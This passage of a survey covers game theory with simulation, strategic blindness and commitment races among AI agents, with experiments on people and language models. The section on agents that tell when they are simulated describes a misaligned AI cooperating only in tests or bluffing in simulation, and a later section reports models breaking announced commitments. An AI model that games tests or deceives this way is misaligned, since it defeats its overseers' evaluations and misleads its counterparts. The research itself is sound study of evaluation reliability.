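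The same model gives the opposite result when the problem is a lack of trust. Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the full $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and declines, so neither gains anything.

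Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 on a programmer to simulate the AI. In the equilibrium that this adds, Bobble instructs the AI to defect 7% of the time. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. In thousands of dollars, her two options earn the same:

$$\text{trust blindly: } 0.93\times 25-0.07\times 100=16.25 \qquad \text{simulate: } 0.93\times 25-7=16.25$$

Bobble earns 25 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, Bobble earns 150 only when Alice has not simulated it, which happens one time in six, so Bobble still averages 25. Compared with walking out, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The AI must sometimes defect, because if it always cooperated, Alice would stop paying to check.

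Alice simulates just as often when simulation is cheaper. If it cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750 on average, but she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This equilibrium exists only if simulation costs no more than $20,000. The equilibrium without trust also exists at a cost of $7,000, because if Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, she will walk out without simulating.

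Kovařík and colleagues extended this result to a class they call generalized trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit first to a definite action. Apart from some cases involving ties, simulation adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by little enough. The simulated player's best commitment benefits the simulator in these games, whereas in the Commitment Game and the demand game, A's best commitment makes B worse off.

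The model also confirms Schelling's remark that ignorance never helps in zero-sum games. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in such a game, whatever simulation costs, the simulator does at least as well as it would without it. For example, suppose A and B each pick a number, and A pays B 1 unit if the numbers match, while B pays A 1 unit if they don't. If B can simulate A for free, B can match A's number and win every time.

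Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose B proposes a joint startup that would earn each of them 100. A would keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which B could try to guess from 456,976 possibilities. If B succeeds, B ends up with 200 and A with −10. If B fails, it goes to jail and gets −999. B would never guess at random, so without simulation A accepts the proposal and both earn 100. If B can simulate A's choice of password for less than 100, B will steal the money. A foresees this and declines, so neither earns the 100. Here too, B would gain from being visibly unable to simulate A, but only because A could then safely cooperate.

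In another example, an intermediate simulation cost is best. The game is unfair to B if B never simulates A, and unfair to A if B always does. Either player can opt out, so both can profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use.

### Simulating without giving in

The model assumes that a simulator always best-responds to what it learns. This rules out threats that B would rather not carry out when the time comes, and therefore selective policies. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption limits how widely their results apply.

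The harm that Kovařík and colleagues found in the Commitment Game depends on this assumption, because B is harmed by simulating A and then yielding. Suppose B could bind itself to answer Left with Down, and to answer Right with Down 60% of the time and Up 40% of the time. A would then earn 1 from Left but only 0.8 from Right. A responsive A that knew the rule would play Left, and B would earn 2 − *c* even though it always simulates. But against a stubborn A that always plays Right, B would earn 0.4 − *c* instead of 1 − *c*.

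### Rivals that randomize unpredictably

The 2023 model also assumes that a simulation predicts random draws. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the simulator learns the probability of each of its rival's actions, but not which action the rival will draw. The simulator still always best-responds, and it breaks ties in the rival's favor.

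This change undoes the benefit in the simplest trust game. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If it cooperates, she and Bob each earn $20,000, and if it defects, it keeps her money. Simulating it costs her $2,000. Alice would trust a robot that always cooperated, but she would also trust one that cooperated 99% of the time, which is better for Bob. He can keep lowering the rate until it is just above 83.3%, where trusting the robot earns Alice almost nothing. She then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend.

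Bob stops lowering the robot's cooperation rate earlier if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, which earns each of them $10,000 if it cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. Once the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits a robot at that threshold and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. If simulating is cheap enough, both make a profit.

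In the Commitment Game, a B that simulates does worse when A can commit to probabilities. If B is sure to simulate, A can play Left with probability 1/3 and Right otherwise. Up and Down then each earn B 2/3 before the cost of simulating, compared with 1 when A could commit only to a definite action. If B breaks the tie in A's favor by playing Up, A averages 2.33. B can also guarantee itself 2/3 without simulating.

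If A has settled on a single set of probabilities and B expects them, B learns nothing new by simulating. Unpredictable randomness therefore also preserves all the original equilibria at any positive simulation cost, including the one with claims of 40 and 60 that low-cost simulation would otherwise remove. But it restores cooperation in games like the one with the password, because Bob can generate his password at random and a simulation that shows only probabilities will not reveal it.

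Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also proved that this kind of simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The simulated player can threaten harsh responses to every move except one and leave the simulator with only its guaranteed minimum payoff for that one, so the simulator has nothing to gain by simulating. For games in general, they showed that deciding whether simulation adds a better equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

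### Joint simulation and programs that run each other

Two agents can also watch a simulation together. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that simulates both agents facing the choice they are about to make. The simulated agents have the same device, which simulates a further pair, and so on. Each attempt to simulate has a small chance of failing, say 1%, which ends the chain. The innermost pair chooses first, and each outer pair sees the choices of all the pairs inside it before making its own. Only the real pair's choice affects the payoffs.

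An agent in this chain can't tell whether it is real, and with a 1% failure rate, the chance that it is real is 1%. In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other gets nothing. If both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then defect, an agent that defects first earns 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, it causes the real pair to defect and earn 1 each. Defecting first therefore earns 1.04 on average, while cooperating earns 3. A single layer of simulation would not work, because agents that had watched a simulation would know that they were real and would defect.

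Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with the chance of another layer as the discount factor. By the folk theorem, if that chance is high enough, the players can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the other could limit it to. In Chicken, for example, both drivers can swerve in equilibrium. Going straight gets a driver 1 if it is real, but if it is simulated, the real drivers will switch to the equilibrium in which that driver swerves and gets −1.

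In the demand game, a player that claims 100 can hold the other to zero, so the theorem covers a 99:1 split as well as 50:50. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example of extortion in which one agent must accept being exploited whenever the number of layers below is divisible by ten. They expect joint simulation to improve outcomes in practice because each player has to agree to it and will do so only if it expects to gain. This requirement protects a player from ending up worse off, but not from getting a small share of the gain. If two bargainers would otherwise average 10 units each, a split of 89 and 11 is better for both.

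Agents can get similar results without a shared device if their owners submit programs that can read and run each other. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects averages only 1.2 against this one.

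*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) generalized this design to more than two players and to rules that respond to a longer history of simulated actions. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain essentially the same range of payoffs as joint simulation. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome that programs comparing source code can.

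These programs do not always best-respond. The copying program cooperates after seeing the other program cooperate, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. Its owner chose this rule in advance, so it follows a selective policy. However, the model assumes the owners choose their programs simultaneously. If one owner can submit a greedy program first and let the other owner see it, the owners themselves are in a commitment race.

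### Agents that can tell when they are being simulated

In all of these models, a simulated agent behaves as the real one would. Kovařík and colleagues noted in 2023 that this may become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable, and that an owner might share fake source code or change the code afterwards. If Bobble's AI could tell when it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, and Alice would pay $7,000 for a misleading result.

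*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the value of testing depends on whether an AI can recognize tests. An AI coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Suppose a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, whether or not the task is a test. If the assistant then passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognizes tests would pass all of them, so the odds would remain even. The paper also cites a case in which the model Claude 3.7 correctly recognized a test and took that into account when deciding how to answer.

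Simulation works better on an agent that can't tell it is being simulated. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a simulator that tests an agent one or more times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. The agent doesn't remember earlier tests. Suppose it earns 1 if it behaves well once deployed, 4 if it behaves badly once deployed, and 0 if it fails a test. With one test, its best strategy is to behave well two thirds of the time. With three tests, its best strategy is to always behave well.

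Some tasks are harder to simulate convincingly than others. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer are confident that a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs the size of a donation could not tell a simulated run from a real one. They expect it to be much harder to simulate the task convincingly for an agent that must make the payment through its owner's online bank account, since the simulator would have to replicate the bank's systems.

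In the demand game, an A that can tell when it is being simulated can also bluff. Its simulated copy can claim 99 without penalty, whatever the real A later claims. If B believes the simulation and claims 1, B gets 1 unit even when the real A has claimed only 50.

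## Experiments with people and with AI agents

If the game models are right, B should refuse to look at A's claim when A can see the refusal, and should look when a refusal would be hidden from A. Poulsen and Roos tested this with paid volunteers, in the most direct experiment on strategic blindness in people. Other bargaining experiments are about ignorance of something else, such as what an offer is worth to the other side. Recent studies have covered AI agents that read, predict or bind one another, but in most of them the researchers decide what each agent sees.

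### Refusing to see the other player's claim

Poulsen and Roos ran their sessions at the University of Copenhagen in 2006 with 254 subjects. In the demand game, 74 subjects played with no choice, 72 with a visible choice, 44 with a hidden choice and 64 with a late choice. Each subject played 15 rounds in the same role, A or B, with a randomly drawn partner each round. Each pair divided 100 points, worth about $3.60. After each round, both players learned what the other had claimed and whether B had looked.

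When A could see the choice, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look in the first round. The share refusing rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round and passed 85% towards the end, averaging 71% over all rounds. In the other two versions, where refusing could not affect A's claim, most B players looked from the start. They refused 18% of the time when the choice was hidden and 11% of the time when it came after A's claim.

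B players seem to have learned from their results. The more a player had earned on average in earlier rounds without looking, the more likely that player was to refuse the information again. It takes longer to learn to avoid harmful information than to learn to collect useful information. The first-round figure may be a better guide to one-time bargaining, where nobody can discover the advantage of not looking by trial and error.

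The table gives average claims and earnings in points over all 15 rounds.

| Version and B's decision | A's claim | B's claim | A earned | B earned | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible choice, B did not look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Visible choice, B looked | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Hidden choice, B did not look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Hidden choice, B looked | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
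| Late choice, B did not look | 59.5 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 | 54.2 |
| Late choice, B looked | 59.5 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 34.6 | 80.9 |
| No choice, B always saw the claim | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |

When A could see that B was blind, both players usually claimed exactly 50, so few pairs clashed. When A could not see whether B was blind, A claimed about 60 either way. Blind B players who claimed about 50 clashed with A in roughly half of their encounters, and both players lost everything in each clash. Hidden blindness therefore hurt A almost as much as B.

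Joint earnings were only 83.5 in the version without a choice because many B players who saw a greedy claim deliberately asked for more than the remainder, which left both players with nothing. About 22% of B players did this when A claimed 65, 32% when A claimed 70, 35% when A claimed 75 and 70% when A claimed 80. Poulsen and Roos attribute these refusals to concerns about fairness and reciprocity. Joint earnings were higher when A could see that B did not know A's claim, because B then saw no greedy claim to refuse.

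The refusals also explain why A players claimed about 60 when the theory predicts 99 or 100. At those rates of refusal, claiming 65 earned A about 51 points on average, 70 earned 48, 75 earned 49, and 80 earned 24, so A had little to gain from claiming much more than half. The B players as a group in effect followed a selective policy, although they chose their responses after seeing the claim and probably acted as much from annoyance as from strategy.

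As a result, visible blindness helped B much less in the laboratory than in the model, where it raises B's payoff from 1 to 50. In the experiment, visibly blind B players earned about 15 points more than those who looked in the same version, and about 12 more than those who had no choice. An agent that yields would have more to gain from blindness than these people did, because its rival could safely claim 99.

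B players chose whether to look, so those who refused may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their earnings. Comparing the averages for all B players in each version, whether or not they looked, avoids this problem. B players averaged about 42 points in the visible version and 34.6 in the version without a choice, and joint earnings were 87.4 and 83.5. The visible option still helped, but by less than the figures for blind pairs suggest. The hidden option seems to have hurt B players, who averaged about 31.5 points, less than when they had to look, because the minority who stayed blind did so badly. That minority made only about 60 decisions, so the estimate is rough.

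The gain also depended on the obvious 50:50 split, and the experiment did not include stubborn rivals. It also tested only part of strategic blindness. A blind B player did not see A's claim but could still think about A, and to coordinate on 50, B had to expect that A would also find an equal split obvious. The experiment therefore supports not observing a rival's commitment, but it gives no evidence about refusing to reason about the rival.

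People may also be slower to see the advantage in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with a 2006 experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two firms choose how much to produce and when to decide. Deciding early was always the better choice, yet a substantial proportion of subjects waited, and it fell only slowly. One possible explanation, suggested by a reviewer of Poulsen and Roos's paper, is that a player dividing a fixed sum can easily see how a first mover exploits a second mover. In the game with firms, players must also work out how both firms' output affects profits.

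### Ultimatum games with prior commitments

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. The responder can accept or reject the offer, and if they reject it, both usually get nothing. If the responder can set a minimum acceptable offer in advance, that minimum is a commitment, and a proposer who learns of it has the same problem as B in the demand game.

In an experiment by Poulsen and Tan (2007), responders stated the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers could see this minimum for free before making their offer. According to the summary by Conrads and Irlenbusch, one third of the proposers chose not to look and offered half. Those who looked offered exactly the minimum. Responders set higher minimums when proposers could look than when they could not, so having that option hurt the proposers.

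This result supports the main premise of strategic blindness, that people demand more when they expect the other side to learn of the demand and adapt. It does not show that blindness helped individual proposers. Proposers chose whether to look while responders were setting their minimums, so a responder could not react to a particular proposer's refusal to look. Because the blindness was hidden, a proposer could do at least as well by looking and offering the minimum.

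In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested how far people exploit the power to commit first. Their 288 subjects in Jena, Germany, played 16 rounds, each with a different partner. Each pair had €12 to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. One third of the subjects played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer did not know the responder's minimum. In a second version, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In a third, both players made binding commitments simultaneously and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer.

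A purely self-interested responder who can commit first should insist on €10, because the proposer would otherwise get only €2, but no responder did. Commitments averaged about €6.45 across the two versions that allowed them, and most were near an equal split of €6. Proposers in the ordinary game used their first-mover advantage more aggressively than these responders did, and the difference grew with experience. In late rounds, almost every pair in the two versions with commitments reached an efficient agreement, whereas rejections continued to waste money in the ordinary game.

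In the version with simultaneous commitments, which comes closest to a commitment race, a responder could not see whether the proposer was also committing. Responders committed to amounts above half less often than when only they could commit, and to exactly half more often. Proposers also committed, mostly to an equal split, although they could do at least as well by waiting to see the responder's commitment and then offering exactly that amount.

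No proposer in this experiment could refuse to see the responder's commitment. The rules kept proposers ignorant of it at first, then revealed it before they made an offer. Still, a proposer would have gained little from strategic blindness, since one who gave way to the average commitment kept about €5.55, close to the €6 of an equal split. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the responders' restraint. If so, agents that care only about their own payoffs may not show the same restraint.

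Seeing a rival's commitment does not always affect behavior. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders chose a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment credible. Proposers could also commit, and the researchers varied whether responders learned of that commitment before making their own, but this did not change what responders did. Chlaß and Miettinen, by contrast, found that responders became more cautious when proposers could commit. The two experiments differ in whether a player can back out by paying a penalty and in what the researchers varied, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

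### Not knowing what an offer is worth to the other side

Conrads and Irlenbusch studied a different kind of ignorance with 592 subjects in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer chose between two offers, X and Y. X always paid the proposer more, €6 if the responder accepted. Half the time, at random, X was also better for the responder. The other half, it left the responder with only €1, while Y would have paid the two almost equally. Responders always knew which case applied and could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

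The table shows how many responders were willing to accept X when it paid them only €1.

| What the proposer knew | Responders willing to accept €1 |
|---|---|
| The proposer always knew the responder's payoff | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The proposer could not know it | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The proposer chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| The proposer chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| The proposer tried to find out and succeeded, where attempts failed half the time | 8 of 20 (40%) |
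| The proposer did not know, by choice or because an attempt had failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| The responder could not tell what the proposer knew | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Ignorant proposers did better in each comparison, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The difference between proposers who chose to find out and those who chose not to could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The differences in the version with failed attempts (p = 0.08) and between the first two rows (p = 0.08, one-sided) are suggestive.

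About a quarter of proposers chose not to learn the payoffs when the responder would know of that choice, and about an eighth when the responder would not. Like the B players in Copenhagen, some seem to have valued ignorance mainly when the other side could see it. But ignorance helped these proposers because responders were more willing to forgive an unfair offer that might not have been intended. The responder moved last and had made no commitment for the proposer to avoid learning about. A responder who cared only about money would accept either offer whatever the proposer knew, so ignorance of the payoffs would be worthless. In the demand game, by contrast, B's visible ignorance of a commitment leads A to ask for less, even if A is purely self-interested.

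Ignorance of payoffs does not always help. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers to opponents who did not know how much money was at stake.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides a similar case with language models. Models from several families bargained as buyers and sellers, with incomplete information about each other's reservation prices, the limits beyond which they would not trade. The uninformed side benefited from its ignorance, contrary to what game theory predicts. But not knowing a seller's reservation price differs from not knowing its commitments, because the price reflects what the deal is worth to the seller, who can still demand more than that price.

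### Language models that read each other's programs

When agents submit programs that can read one another, anyone can check whether a program uses its rival's code, so an agent can show that it refuses to look. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied language models in this setting, first testing whether they can understand a rival's program. Given the code of one of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models were less accurate on programs that randomize.

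In the main experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play games for them. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other player takes a coin of their color. Each of 10 runs had 10 stages. From the second stage on, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. When the new program ran, it received the opponent's current code as input. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

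Agents of all three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, despite their instructions. In a simulated evolutionary contest, the agents that simply maximized their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tracked how much each program used the opponent's code when it ran. The score was highest in the first stage and then fell sharply. The agents were still adapting to their opponents, however, so the drop did not amount to strategic blindness. The model writing each program still received the opponent's previous program, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of later strategic responses as independent of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents found that simple rules such as copying the opponent's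 last move worked well, so their programs no longer needed to analyze code.

An agent could therefore write a program that ignored its rival's code, but the agent itself could not choose to avoid seeing the rival's earlier code. The researchers did not test whether ignoring the code made opponents less demanding, and the games give little reason to expect that it would. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player committed to defecting gains nothing from letting the other player see that commitment, because the other player's best response is to defect as well. In the demand game, the best response is to give way.

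Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, built an agent that always looks at the other player's policy. A language model receives the policy's source code, writes a best response to it as a program, then improves the program using test results and scores. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. In such games, both players can benefit when one knows the other's plan. In the demand game, the same procedure would produce a yielding agent, which a responsive rival could exploit.

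### Agents that can make and break commitments

Agents could also avoid a commitment race if no commitment took effect until everyone had agreed to it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* trained agents under such a rule, using small learning systems, not language models. In each step, every agent proposed an action for itself, saw all the proposals, and then decided whether to commit. If all committed, they had to carry out their proposals. Otherwise, all were free to act as they liked.

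Two agents trained this way learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents trained independently without the commitment device learned to defect. In a game where one player's gain in each step is the other's loss, agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents accepted the joint proposals more than 99% of the time. When a partner always proposed to defect, the trained agents declined to commit and defected too.

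These agents could not avoid seeing each other's proposals, because the rule that decided whether to commit always took every proposal as an input. They also had no need to avoid them, because a proposal to take 99 units would bind nobody unless the other side accepted it, so an agent could not gain by proposing first. If the other side declined, the trained agents chose their actions without using the proposals. The experiment shows that agents can learn to cooperate when commitments require consent, but it does not cover a rival that can bind itself without the other side's consent, which is the case that strategic blindness is meant to address.

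A language model's announcement may not be a commitment. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026), three frontier models played six repeated games in groups. In each of 10 rounds, an agent formed a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted. When agents departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan already contained the departure more than 90% of the time. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

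Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that commit the speaker to nothing. Payoff gaps between them appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. An agent that gave way to every announced demand in such a group would often yield to a bluff. This is a reason to ignore announcements, but it differs from the reason for strategic blindness, which concerns commitments that the rival will carry out.

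### Predicting a rival without contact

Agents can also respond to one another without reading code or exchanging messages. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025), a research note from the AI safety training program MATS, is about evaluating prediction among agents that influence each other without communicating and whose interests only partly agree. A strategically blind agent would choose not to make such predictions. Evaluating prediction can help establish whether models can work out a rival's commitment without being told, which is a separate question from whether they would do better by not trying.

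In a comment on related work, Chan argued that models need more than a willingness to cooperate to be able to cooperate at a distance. A model that merely expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with a model that exploits it, and Chan cited some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. So in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can be exploited if it fails to predict the other agent, whereas in the demand game the danger is that it predicts the other agent and gives in.

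In other experiments, researchers tell a model how similar the other agent is to it and observe its choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), this information could lead models to cooperate, but the reasoning varied even within one model. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told the other agent was 80% similar. It reasoned that both agents would see that defection was better whatever the other did, and defected. In another case with the same similarity, it treated its own choice as evidence about the other's, calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. In a third, it defected although it was told the other agent was 100% similar.

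Training can shift a model between these two ways of reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself and was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. The training favored attempts in which the model considered only the effects of its own action and therefore defected. Afterwards, its answers to abstract questions were also more sympathetic to causal decision theory. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models, even without such training, consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once.

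In the similarity experiments, the researchers give the model information about its counterpart and measure how the model uses it. The results do not show whether a model would choose not to have that information.

### Withholding information about a rival

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) varied what language models could see while setting prices in competition with other sellers. When the models received the full history and could see the rival's prices, 96–99% of their written plans discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When they received only a summary and could not see the rival's prices, 3–6% did.

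So what a model sees strongly affects whether it writes about its rival. But these two conditions differ both in the form of the history and in whether prices are visible, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. A written plan is also an incomplete record of how a model reached its decision. Hiding a rival's prices does not remove all of the rival's influence. One agent in the study could still raise its price by following its own sales and profits, which depend partly on what the rival charges. The researchers, not the models, decided what was visible, and the prices were not commitments because sellers could change them in the next round.

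Strategic blindness would matter less to models if they made little use of what they learned about a rival. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found something like this in negotiations over several issues at once. The models often worked out the other side's preferences accurately and early, but did not reliably turn that knowledge into bargaining leverage. However, this finding concerns preferences rather than commitments, and giving way to a fixed demand takes much less skill than using knowledge of someone's preferences over many turns. A model that cannot plan a good exchange of concessions may still see that accepting 1 unit is better than getting nothing.

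No published experiment appears to have given AI agents the choice that Poulsen and Roos gave their subjects, to learn a rival's binding claim or visibly refuse to. Researchers could run one by replacing the Prisoner's Dilemma in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's setup with the demand game and letting one model publish its program before the other. Both the researchers and the rival could then check whether a program was blind by tracing its use of the rival's code. Keeping the model that writes the program from thinking about its rival would be harder. If both sides run on the same model, each can estimate the other's claim by asking what it would claim in the other's place.

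## Arguments about refusing to think about rivals one has never met

Agents that never exchange a signal can still affect each other if each can work out how the other decides. For example, two AI systems too far apart to communicate may each use some resources in ways the other would like if each predicts that the other will too. Each can also predict what terms the other insists on. Kokotajlo considered this kind of interaction, called acausal, a particularly important source of commitment races. He argued that in this setting many other agents observe one's thoughts and act on them, so one cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer.

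If a rival A never contacts B, it can influence B only through B's own reasoning about A. Strategic blindness therefore seems easy, since B only has to avoid thinking about A. People have argued only informally about whether this works, mostly in online discussions among Kokotajlo and his readers.

### The blindfold exchange

One reader objected that Kokotajlo's post ignored communication. A commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and the other side can refuse to learn of it. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold so that the opponent gains nothing by visibly removing their own steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to remove the wheel. The reader thought this worked even better between agents that only predict each other, because either one can decline to simulate the other.

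Kokotajlo replied that if B does not simulate A, B cannot see A, but A can still see B. He compared B's refusal to a commitment, because B binds itself to act on the beliefs it held before learning anything about A, hoping that A will notice and adapt.

B needs the open direction, because blindness moderates A's claim only if A knows about it. But the open direction also lets B use blindness to attack. If A simulates B, finds that B is blind and has settled on claiming 99, and then does what is best for itself, A claims 1. The table shows what happens between two yielding agents in the demand game when each knows which of them simulates the other.

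| Who simulates whom | Result |
|---|---|
| Only B simulates A | A gets 99 and B gets 1 |
| Only A simulates B | B gets 99 and A gets 1 |
| Neither simulates the other | 50 each if both expect an equal split, otherwise possibly a clash |
| Each simulates the other | Neither can finish until one stops and commits, and that one gets 99 |

So B is still in the race when it refuses to simulate A, because refusing is a way of moving first, and B gains most by doing it before learning anything about A. Kokotajlo accepted that this pressure applies to defensive commitments as well as greedy ones. An agent that wants to be harder to exploit also has a reason to commit before it thinks about what others will do, so that its decision does not depend on theirs.

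The safety of acting on prior beliefs also depends on what those beliefs are. If B's prior is that most agents claim 60, B's best claim without learning about its rival is 40, and a rival that can read B's prior will claim 60. If B's prior is that everyone claims 50 and A's is that B will claim 40, B will claim 50 and A will claim 60, and their claims will conflict.

### Sensing the move but not the commitment

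The reader also proposed an improvement on the blindfold. The driver keeps it on but adds a laser scanner that beeps to show whether the other car has swerved. The driver still can't tell whether the rival has a steering wheel, because the scanner gives the same signal for a car with no steering wheel as for one whose driver is holding the wheel straight. If both drivers have scanners, the reader argued, they are back in ordinary Chicken, except that neither has a reason to throw out the wheel.

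Kokotajlo pointed out that a driver with the scanner loses to one with a plain blindfold. Suppose B wears a plain blindfold and drives straight, while A has a scanner. A's scanner shows that B has not swerved, so A swerves. With the payoffs used earlier, B scores 1 and A scores −1. B wins because only A can react to the other driver.

The reader answered that a blindfolded driver can still swerve. The blindfold only forces the driver to rely on prior beliefs, and a scanner adds information that may prevent a crash. Leaving the scanner at home helps only if the rival knows about it. The reader's objection is right when the rival doesn't know. If the other driver goes straight one time in ten whatever we do, a driver without a scanner averages −0.1, while one whose scanner works in time to react averages 0.8. Both points are correct under different conditions, as with hidden and visible blindness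 in the demand game.

Kokotajlo's larger worry was that choosing the equipment becomes a commitment race of its own. Suppose each driver secretly chooses either a scanner or a plain blindfold, and drivers who choose the blindfold go straight. Two drivers with scanners play ordinary Chicken and average −0.1 each, the payoff in its randomized equilibrium.

| | Rival has a scanner | Rival has a plain blindfold |
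|---|---|---|
| We have a scanner | −0.1 | −1 |
| We have a plain blindfold | 1 | −10 |

These payoffs have the structure of Chicken. Each driver wants the plain blindfold if the rival has a scanner, and a scanner if the rival has the plain blindfold. In the randomized equilibrium, each picks the plain blindfold about 11% of the time. They crash in about 2% of encounters, twice as often as in the original game, and their average payoff is about −0.2 each. If both are confident that the other will bring a scanner, both choose the plain blindfold and they crash every time.

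The scanner gives B no protection in the demand game, because A's claim is both its move and its commitment. If B senses the claim and responds to it, B is just a yielding agent. Ignoring commitments helps only when the rival's move leaves open a question that its commitment would settle, such as whether a car now going straight will swerve.

### Putting off thoughts about adversaries

Kokotajlo later suggested a less drastic form of blindness in a discussion with Wei Dai, who developed an early version of updateless decision theory. Dai had found a trade-off for any agent with limited time to think. If the agent reasons for longer, it may work out what other agents committed to early, and they may have made those commitments because they predicted that it would. If it stops reasoning early, it may bind itself to something foolish.

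In Dai's version of the problem, the agent reasons with a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what another agent's program will output, and improves those probabilities as it computes. Kokotajlo proposed that the agent keep this process running but resolve not to think much yet about what exploitative or adversarial agents might do. It would return to the subject only after theorizing more about commitment races and cooperation and adopting a bargaining strategy with good properties. He called this infohazard management, where an infohazard is information that is harmful to know.

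The proposal has a clear advantage over permanent ignorance. Once the agent has a strategy that it will stick to, it can look at its rivals' commitments without inviting exploitation, and it can take what a stubborn rival leaves. Kokotajlo listed the proposal as one tool among several, and said only that things might mostly work out if agents did something like this before they learned too much about each other.

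#### What general theory gives away

An agent that refuses to think about rivals it has never met may still study commitment races in general, but the general theory contains information about rivals. If the agent accepts Kokotajlo's argument, it has learned that a certain kind of rival will commit early and greedily. That can lead it to claim less, even though it has not considered any particular rival.

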